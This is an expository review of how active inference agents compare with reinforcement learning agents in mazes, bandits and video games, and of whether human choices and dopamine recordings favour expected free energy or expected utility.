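Researchers have tested active inference agents against reinforcement learning agents in mazes, video games, gambling problems and robot simulations. The active inference agents usually score higher. But an agent's score also depends on its model, planner and settings, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that minimising expected free energy (G) is a better objective than maximising reward.

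### What a fair comparison needs

A test can attribute a difference in scores to the objective only if it meets five conditions:

- The agents have the same model of the task and the same information. An agent that already knows the possible locations of a goal has less to learn than one that doesn't.
- All the agents plan in a closed loop. The reward maximiser in the simulated T-maze ignored the cue because it could not plan to act on what the cue showed.
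- The scale of reward is matched. Researchers who tune the inverse temperature β should tune the other agents' exploration settings too.
- At least one reinforcement learning agent has an exploration bonus. Otherwise the test may only show that exploring is better than not exploring.
- The researchers also run the active inference agent without its epistemic term, which is called an ablation. If the score doesn't fall, the term was not responsible for the agent's success.

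### Finding a distant reward

The agent in the 2009 mountain-car demonstration had in effect been shown the solution during training, whereas a reinforcement learner normally has to find the summit itself. The demonstration was therefore not a comparison of this kind.

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent on this harder version of the problem, where the task gave a reward only for reaching the goal. The agent could see the state but had to learn how the car responded to its actions. At each step it searched for the action sequence with the lowest free energy of the expected future, the proposed replacement for G. This objective rewarded the agent for learning about the car's dynamics.

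The experiment also included two other versions of the agent. One ignored information gain and pursued only reward, while the other had a bonus for actions whose results its model predicted with high variance. Each version had five runs of 25 episodes, with at most 200 steps per episode. The full agent reached optimal performance in a single episode, while the other two on average failed to explore well enough. The reward-only agent stayed in the region a car can reach by moving at random, but the full agent visited almost every combination of position and speed.

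The agents otherwise had the same design, so information gain probably caused the difference. But the planner searched only fixed action sequences, so unlike a Bayes-adaptive planner, the reward-only agent could not account for how exploring might later help it find the goal.

The advantage disappeared in a second task with a rare reward, catching a ball in a cup, where all three agents reached their best performance in about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random movements were enough to find that reward.

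They also tested the full agent on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot that receives frequent rewards. It did substantially better than soft actor-critic, a form of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, did after 100 episodes. However, soft actor-critic learns without a model, so the advantage could come from having a model and planning with it. In a maze without rewards, the full agent covered more ground in 35 episodes than a randomly moving agent, a weak baseline.

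Sajid and colleagues mention a cleaner comparison from 2018, in which Cullen and others found that active inference agents did better in the video game Doom than otherwise similar agents without the epistemic term.

### When the goal moves

Sajid and colleagues used their frozen lake to test how agents respond to change. The lake is a three-by-three grid with the Frisbee at location 6 and a hole at location 8, or the reverse. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them or has made 15 moves, and finding the Frisbee scores 100. In one condition the Frisbee stayed where it was. In the other, it swapped places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. Each agent had 200 runs of 500 episodes:

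| Agent | Average score, fixed goal | Average score, moving goal |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Q-learning is a model-free method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The Bayesian agent learned a model and planned with it.

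The active inference agent started with a model of where each move led and of the only two possible arrangements of the Frisbee and the hole, which it treated as two values of a hidden state. It should therefore fail once after each of the five swaps and have an even chance of failing in the first episode. That makes 5.5 failures on average in 500 episodes, for a score of 98.9, which is exactly what it achieved.

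The Bayesian agent learned where the reward was by counting its experiences. After 20 successes at a location, it would need 20 failures to bring its estimated chance of reward there back to one half. The counts kept growing, so the agent took longer to recover after each successive swap. It was described as using Thompson sampling, but it explored less than that suggests because it drew 50 possible models and averaged their values instead of acting on a single draw. Averaging removes most of the randomness that makes Thompson sampling explore.

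The objective does not explain the difference in scores. Finding either the hole or the Frisbee reveals where the other is, so the epistemic term gives the agent no reason to prefer one location. A reward maximiser with the same model would also try the other location after one failure. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about where the hole and the Frisbee are might do as well.

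The simulations also varied the rewards, with the active inference agent's preferences set to match. With a reward of 100 for the Frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored 99.77 and the active inference agent 99.52, and both took about three moves. Without any rewards, these two agents scored 39.94 and 44.00 respectively because they continued to explore, while the Q-learning agent went round in circles until the episode ended.

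When the only reward was a penalty for the hole, all three agents avoided both locations and scored 0. The active inference agent's caution fits its preferences. Sajid and colleagues translated a reward of −100 into a log preference of −log 5, or −1.61. An even chance of falling in the hole therefore lowers the expected log preference by about 0.80 nats, while learning the arrangement provides at most 0.69 nats of information.

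### Choosing among slot machines

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, called arms, without knowing how often each one pays. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, gave all their agents the same rule for learning from payments. The agents differed only in how they used their beliefs to choose an arm, so this test isolates the choice rule much better than the frozen lake does.

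Let n be the number of times the agent has pulled an arm, plus 2 for its initial belief that every payment rate is equally likely. If a payment is worth 1, the active inference agent approximately chooses the arm with the highest value of

β × estimated payment rate + 1/(2n)

The second term is a bonus for learning about the arm. Marković and colleagues compared this rule with two established methods. Bayesian upper confidence bound (UCB) scores each arm by a high percentile of its possible payment rates, and the percentile rises with the number of trials. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a payment rate for each arm from the agent's belief, replaces any draw below the arm's estimated average with that average, and chooses the arm with the highest value.

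In the first set of problems, the payment rates never changed. Each problem had 10 to 80 arms. All but one paid half the time, and the other paid 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often. Active inference did better at first but worse in the long run. With 10 arms, it was ahead only up to about 10,000 trials. Marković and colleagues ran 1,000 agents in each condition and found that some had settled on the wrong arm.

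The formula shows how this can happen. The simulations used the equivalent of β = 0.2. Suppose the best arm gives a reward on 60% of pulls but has done so only 21 times in its first 48. The agent estimates its rate at 0.44, so its score is 0.2 × 0.44 + 1/100 = 0.098. An ordinary arm that the agent has pulled many times scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100. The best arm's score can't change unless the agent pulls it, so the agent may never try it again. Under Bayesian UCB, the rising percentile would eventually raise the neglected arm's score enough for the agent to try it again.

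Even a few such agents can greatly increase the average loss. An agent stuck on an ordinary arm loses 0.1 payments per trial, or 100,000 over a million trials. If 1% of agents got stuck, they would add 1,000 to the average loss. The theoretical minimum loss in this problem grows as roughly 45 × log(trials), which is about 620 after a million trials.

The researchers had expected active inference to do better. They tried reducing the strength of the agent's preferences over time, and also letting the agent learn that strength, but neither solved the problem.

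Active inference did better when the best arm changed occasionally. When the best arm's advantage was fixed, active inference beat both rivals in every condition, although its lead narrowed as the problem became harder. In another version, every arm received a new random reward rate after each change. There, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate active inference rule when there were 10 arms and changes were rare, but only matched an agent that calculated G exactly.

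Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Marković and colleagues chose β by inspecting performance on each type of problem, using the equivalent of 0.2 when the arms stayed the same and 1 for the approximate rule when they changed. They made no comparable adjustment to the other methods. After 5,000 trials, Bayesian UCB was using the 99.98th percentile, which may be too optimistic for an agent whose beliefs keep becoming uncertain. Marković and colleagues also left out information-directed methods and algorithms designed for changing bandits.

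### Learning games from few examples

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an active inference agent built by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free method designed to learn from little data, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. The researchers designed ten simple video games and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each game from the screen image, with ten runs per game.

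AXIOM assumes from the start that an image is a collection of objects that move in simple ways and only occasionally affect one another. It adds parts to its model when something new appears. Its competitors have to learn such regularities with neural networks. The games suit AXIOM's assumptions, since they consist of single-coloured objects that move along continuous paths and occasionally interact. AXIOM also received full-resolution images, while the other agents received smaller ones, as in their published versions.

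The table gives the average total reward. The last column is for AXIOM without its reward for information gain:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
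| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better one in two. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt. It had a lower average than either competitor in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* claims that it was better or on par in every game. BBF and DreamerV3 eventually improved in games where they had seemed to make no progress, so the result concerns how quickly the agents learn rather than how well they can ultimately play.

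The epistemic term does not account for AXIOM's success. Removing it raised the average reward in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are within the variation between runs. According to the AXIOM paper, the term can draw the agent towards informative situations that carry penalties. It seemed to help in Bounce, where AXIOM's average reward fell from 27 to 8 without it.

The structure of the model mattered more. AXIOM regularly merges similar parts of its model, which lets it generalise from a few events. Without merging, its average fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. In another version, the researchers set how close two objects must be to interact in each game, so AXIOM did not have to learn this distance. This version did better than the standard one in nine games, improving from −68 to −18 in Cross.

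AXIOM's model is also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It takes 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and another 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan. Overall, it is faster than DreamerV3, which takes about 1,040 milliseconds, but slower than BBF, which doesn't plan and takes 135.

### Active inference without a planner

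*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) starts from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole probability distribution of its future total reward instead of just the average. The paper's agent, DAIF, learns this distribution through an internal representation that can group similar states together, so it doesn't need to learn how states follow one another or to simulate the future.

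The researchers, at the University of Southern Denmark, tested it on 19 robot control tasks. They ran each task ten times, or five times when the agent had to work from camera images, and ranked the methods by their final reward in each run. DTD3 is a version of their agent without the active inference component. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
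|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | Not tested |
| Standard robots | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | Not tested |
| Standard robots, from images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DSAC is another distributional method, DRND is designed for exploration, and DrQ-v2 is designed for images. DAIF had the best average rank in every group, but took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. Ranks don't measure how much more reward DAIF earned, and Akgül and colleagues report that on some tasks it was only comparable to the best existing method.

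A smaller experiment suggests that DAIF's advantage comes from grouping states. The agent moved around a two-dimensional grid, and in one version only a single hidden dimension mattered for reward. DAIF outperformed the other methods in this version, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem. When no such simplification was possible, it did about as well as ordinary distributional reinforcement learning.

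The comparison with DTD3 is well controlled, but it doesn't test expected free energy (G). Akgül and colleagues state that DAIF has no explicit expected free energy objective and no separate epistemic term. DAIF chooses actions for their expected total reward and explores by adding random noise to those actions, so it is a reward maximiser whose learning method comes from active inference.

### Which tests meet the conditions?

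None of these studies meets all five conditions:

| Test | Same model and information | Closed-loop planning | Matched reward scale | Rival with exploration bonus | Epistemic term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschantz and colleagues, rare rewards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sajid and colleagues, moving goal | No | Rivals only | No | No | No |
| Marković and colleagues | Yes | No, one step ahead | No, tuned for one side | Yes | In effect, by raising β |
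| *AXIOM* | Only in the ablation | Rivals only | Only in the ablation | No | Yes |
| Akgül and colleagues | Yes, with DTD3 | Yes, through learned policies | Yes | Yes | No such term |

The bandit study counts as a partial ablation because very strong preferences (a very high β) make the information bonus negligible. Agents with these preferences did badly because they settled on an arm too soon.

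Cooper and Velasquez came closer to testing the objective alone because their closed-loop agents differed only in whether they received credit for information. Nuijten and colleagues also removed terms one at a time, but their planners did not track future beliefs.

In all five studies in the table, the researchers who built the active inference agent also ran the comparison. The code for the frozen lake, the bandits and AXIOM is public, so other researchers can change the competitors. A simple test would be to give a reward maximiser the active inference agent's model of the frozen lake. If that model is the reason for the agent's result, the reward maximiser should also score about 98.9 when the goal moves.

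## Which account fits human choices and dopamine signals?

Researchers have to infer a person's objective from their choices, whereas they write a simulated agent's objective themselves. They can test whether people prefer to let chance decide between two equally liked prizes, as active inference predicts but expected utility theory does not.

### From choices to evidence

A model of choice scores each option and turns the scores into probabilities, usually with a softmax. Researchers adjust the model's free parameters, such as how much a person likes each prize, until her actual choices are as probable as possible. A model with more parameters can nearly always fit better, so they subtract a penalty. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

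BIC = 2 log P(choices | fitted model) − k log n

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of choices. In this form, a score closer to zero is better, although many papers reverse the sign. With 300 choices, each extra parameter lowers the score by 5.7 points, and random guessing between two options would score −416.

Researchers also need to check that they can tell the models apart. In a model recovery test, they simulate choices with each model, fit all the models to the simulated data and check whether the model that generated the data fits best. If active inference often fits simulated utility maximisers best, then a better fit to human choices is weak evidence for it. Even when one theory clearly fits best, researchers still need to know which of its many assumptions explain the fit, a question Gershman considers fundamental. It matters here because flexible priors and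 losses let either framework fit almost any behaviour.

### A taste for variety

*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction about chance with 20 hungry students. Each student made 300 choices between two lotteries. A lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, and at the end the student received a snack from one of the chosen lotteries. The researchers used the six snacks in the middle of each student's ranking of 18, so that the prizes included no strong favourites. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

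The students could see which snack they won, so minimising expected free energy (G) means maximising the expected log preference plus the entropy of the outcome. A lottery with four equally likely snacks has an entropy of log 4, or 1.386 nats, and a guaranteed snack has none. A student who likes all the snacks equally should therefore choose the lottery if she minimises G, but should be indifferent if she maximises expected utility.

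In a regression that also included expected utility and the variance of utility, 14 students significantly favoured entropy, three significantly avoided it and three showed no clear effect. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then compared two models that differed only in whether they included the entropy term. Both models estimated the students' preferences from their choices. Both also had a precision parameter, which multiplies the scores in the softmax and so sets how consistently a student picks the better-scoring lottery. The table gives the total BIC for all 20 students:

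| Model | Precision fitted to each student | Same precision for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| With entropy | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility only | −4,957 | −5,167 |

When each student had a separate precision, the model with entropy scored 276 points better overall than the expected utility model. It fitted 15 of the 20 students better, although two of those were nearly ties. One student accounted for 182 of the 276 points. This student had the strongest taste for variety, and the expected utility model fitted their choices no better than guessing. When all the students had the same precision, the two models' totals were almost equal.

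The five students whom the expected utility model fitted better were the five with the lowest entropy coefficients in the regression. This suggests that people really differ, with most liking variety, some indifferent to it and a few disliking it. G cannot describe those who dislike variety, because its entropy term always counts in favour of it.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also looked at trials in which the model with entropy gave one lottery at least a 70% chance of being chosen and the other model gave it at most 55%. Students chose that lottery 75% of the time. But the researchers had already fitted both models to these choices, so this was not an independent prediction.

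In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw one colour from the set they chose. They also favoured the sets with more colours, even though they could not win anything.

Neither experiment distinguishes a preference for entropy from a preference for seeing more items, because every item in a set was equally likely. Unequal odds could separate the two. A lottery that gives one snack 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each has an entropy of 0.17 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair draw between two snacks. Someone who liked all the snacks equally and minimised G would choose the fair draw, while someone who preferred seeing more items would choose the four-snack lottery.

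The researchers grant that a utility model could include an entropy term, but argue that active inference requires one, while a utility theorist would be adding it ad hoc. This requirement favours active inference if everyone has a taste for variety. The experiments support the entropy term as a description of most participants, but the three students who avoided variety are evidence against requiring it.

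### Two kinds of curiosity

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguished curiosity about hidden states from curiosity about model parameters. Their study was a simulation with no human participants. A simulated rat chose between a safe option with a small, certain reward and a risky option with a large, uncertain one. In the first task, the rat did not initially know how often the risky option gave a reward and could learn this only by trying it. In the second, the probability of that reward was either 75% or 25%, varying randomly from trial to trial, and a cue showed which applied.

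An agent curious only about parameters did well in the first task when the risky arm usually gave a reward. An agent curious only about hidden states always took the safe arm, because it treated the risky arm's unpredictable results as ambiguity. In the second task, the agent curious about hidden states checked the cue on every trial and earned the most. The agent curious about parameters did worse because what it learned on one trial did not apply to the next. The model therefore predicts that curiosity about parameters fades with experience, but curiosity about a hidden state persists if the state keeps changing.

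Some experiments suggest that animals value information for its own sake. In these experiments, an animal chooses between two options and then waits for its reward. With one option, a signal during the wait reveals what the reward will be, when the animal can no longer change it. Pigeons preferred an option with this signal and an average of two pellets to one that always gave three. Starlings, rats, monkeys and people have shown similar preferences. An agent that valued information only for the reward it later brings would not give up food for such a signal. But the preference would also fit a utility function that included information gain, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may simply enjoy anticipating a reward.

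People also favour unfamiliar options even when familiarity has nothing to do with the outcome, as Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) found in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*. They suggested that the brain uses novelty as a rough measure of uncertainty, an explanation that does not require expected free energy.

Another finding is harder for the 2019 model to explain. Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys wanted an advance signal more when more water was at stake. G adds information to reward, so the same signal should be worth the same amount whatever the stakes. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reproduced the monkeys' behaviour by letting precision rise with the reward, from 0.5 to 2. If the signal is worth 0.5 nats, this raises the probability of choosing it from 56% to 73%. Letting precision rise with the reward is an additional assumption, which they justify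 by arguing that larger rewards attract more attention.

The other finding is that people value information more when they have more choices left in which to use it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 model does not predict this. A closed-loop reward maximiser would show this pattern, as the pump inspection illustrated, and so should an agent using sophisticated inference. People may value information both for itself and for its uses, and the 2019 model captures only the first.

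### Paying for a clue

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted active inference and reinforcement learning models to the choices of 25 people. In each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path that always gave six apples and a risky path that gave zero to 12. The risky path averaged 9.6 apples in one context and 2.4 in the other, and the context changed at random. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context before choosing.

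Participants usually paid. Someone who knew the odds would average 6.8 apples by paying and choosing accordingly, compared with 6 by not paying, so this does not show that participants valued information for itself. Without the ranger's help, they chose the two paths about equally often. The risky path's rewards have an entropy of 1.52 nats in that case, so a preference for entropy like the one in the snack experiment would have favoured that path unless an aversion to variable rewards cancelled the preference.

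The active inference model had a better BIC than either a model-free or a model-based reinforcement learner. It had five free parameters, including separate weights on reward, information about the context and information about the reward probabilities. The reinforcement learners had two and three parameters, none of which was a weight on information. BIC corrects for the number of parameters, but not for the reinforcement learners' lack of an information bonus.

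The fitted model is also more flexible than G because its weights can vary, while those in G are fixed. A reward learner with two adjustable information bonuses could have much the same form. The result therefore supports giving information some value, but a fairer test of active inference would compare its fixed weights with adjustable ones. Setting both information weights to zero would show how much the information terms contribute to the fit.

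A reviewer of an earlier version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, acknowledged the added details of model recovery but asked for a direct comparison of the model's predictions with people's choices. The final version makes this comparison trial by trial. The predictions match the choices well, but the model does not capture participants' occasional attempts at the risky path in the poor context late in the experiment. eLife judged that the study provides solid evidence that people behave "in a manner consistent with the essential ingredients of active inference".

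Zhang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that expected free energy correlated with estimated activity in frontal regions. They acknowledge that some of the regions changed when they corrected for testing many places and times at once. Expected reward is part of expected free energy, so the correlation alone cannot show that the brain computes the whole quantity.

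### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release to many other parts of the brain. In reinforcement learning, the standard account is that brief bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error:

error = reward + value of next state − value of current state

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows. At first, the animal does not expect the juice, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. Once the animal has learned that juice follows the light, the error is 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice does not come, the error is −1.

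Recordings show that the dopamine burst moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, as *Human substantia nigra neurons encode decision outcome* describes. *Rapid Processing of Both Reward Probability and Reward Uncertainty* reports that, in non-human primates, better-than-predicted results excite dopamine neurons and worse-than-predicted results inhibit them.

The simple formula does not explain all dopamine responses. Dopamine neurons also respond to some stimuli that are not rewards, and modern reinforcement learning models typically add a bonus to account for this. The neurons' slower background firing varies with the uncertainty of a reward, as Fiorillo and colleagues found in 2003. The neurons also respond to advance information about a reward and to a switch from one reward to another of equal value. A prediction error that covered both information and reward could explain the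 response to information, so that response alone does not favour active inference.

### Dopamine as confidence in a plan

Active inference links dopamine to precision, which in this theory reflects the agent's confidence that its plans will lead to preferred outcomes. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, give the rule

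precision = α / (1 − expected value)

Here α sets the agent's initial precision, and the value of a plan is the negative KL divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes, so it is never above zero. If α is 8 and the expected value is −3, precision is 2. Precision rises to 4 if good news raises the expected value to −1, and falls to 1 if bad news lowers it to −7.

This account also explains why the dopamine burst moves from the reward to the cue. The light makes the animal confident of getting juice, the juice confirms what it expected, and if no juice comes, it loses that confidence. In this account, dopamine also has an immediate role in choosing actions, because higher precision makes choices less random. Because G includes information gain, useful clues can change precision too.

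To test the account, Schwartenbeck and colleagues scanned people's brains during a "limited offer" game and analysed data from 24 of the players. Each game began with an offer of about 12 or 32 pence and lasted four or eight rounds. In each round, a player could accept the offer or wait. A player who waited might get an offer of 80 pence, keep the current offer or lose it. In a four-round game, the chance of losing the offer rose from about 5% in the first round to 17% in the last.

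The players' choices fitted active inference better than expected utility. As in the snack experiment, the two accounts differed in the entropy of the final outcomes, so the better fit supports the entropy term. Midbrain activity followed the active inference model's estimates of precision from round to round.

The midbrain result is weaker evidence for the precision account than it first appears. Brain scans measure blood flow, so midbrain activity is only a proxy for dopamine. More importantly, the rule makes precision rise and fall with expected value, so a correlation with precision is hard to distinguish from a correlation with value. Schwartenbeck and colleagues present this link between precision and value as an advantage, since it could explain why others have interpreted dopamine as a reward prediction error.

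They argue that their task did not require prediction errors because the players had practised for an hour and had nothing left to learn. But prediction errors continue after learning stops. If a player's position is worth 35 pence, an offer of 80 pence produces an error of +45 pence and losing the offer produces an error of −35 pence, however well she knows the odds.

*Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* also implicates the midbrain in people's reliance on their own estimates over advice. This fits the idea that dopamine affects how much weight the brain gives to a source of information, but that idea is broader than the claim that dopamine reflects confidence in a plan.

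### How experiments could separate the accounts

One test would hold average reward constant and vary the entropy. Suppose a player is offered either a sure 40 pence or a fair coin toss for 80 pence, and her log preferences rise in proportion to the money. If α is 8 and the sure payment has a value of −3, its precision is 2. The coin toss has the same expected log preference but 0.693 nats more entropy, so its precision is 2.42. A prediction error based on average money would be the same for both offers. A larger dopamine response to the coin toss would be evidence against dopamine signalling that error, but a bonus for variable rewards could also produce it.

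Changing dopamine levels with a drug could be more informative. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, propose that two groups of neurons, D1 and D2, represent the average reward by the difference between their connection strengths and the spread of rewards by the sum. Suppose the D1 and D2 strengths are 5 and 3 for a steady option and 8 and 6 for a variable one, so the averages are equal. If more dopamine multiplies the D1 strengths by 1.2 and the D2 strengths by 0.8, the steady option scores 3.6 and the variable one 4.8. Less dopamine would favour the steady option.

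The two theories predict different effects of extra dopamine on someone who chooses a sure payment over a gamble 60% of the time. If dopamine sets precision, enough extra dopamine to double the precision should make her choose the sure payment 69% of the time, because she follows the same preference more consistently. Under Mikhael and Bogacz's theory, more background dopamine should make her choose the gamble more often.
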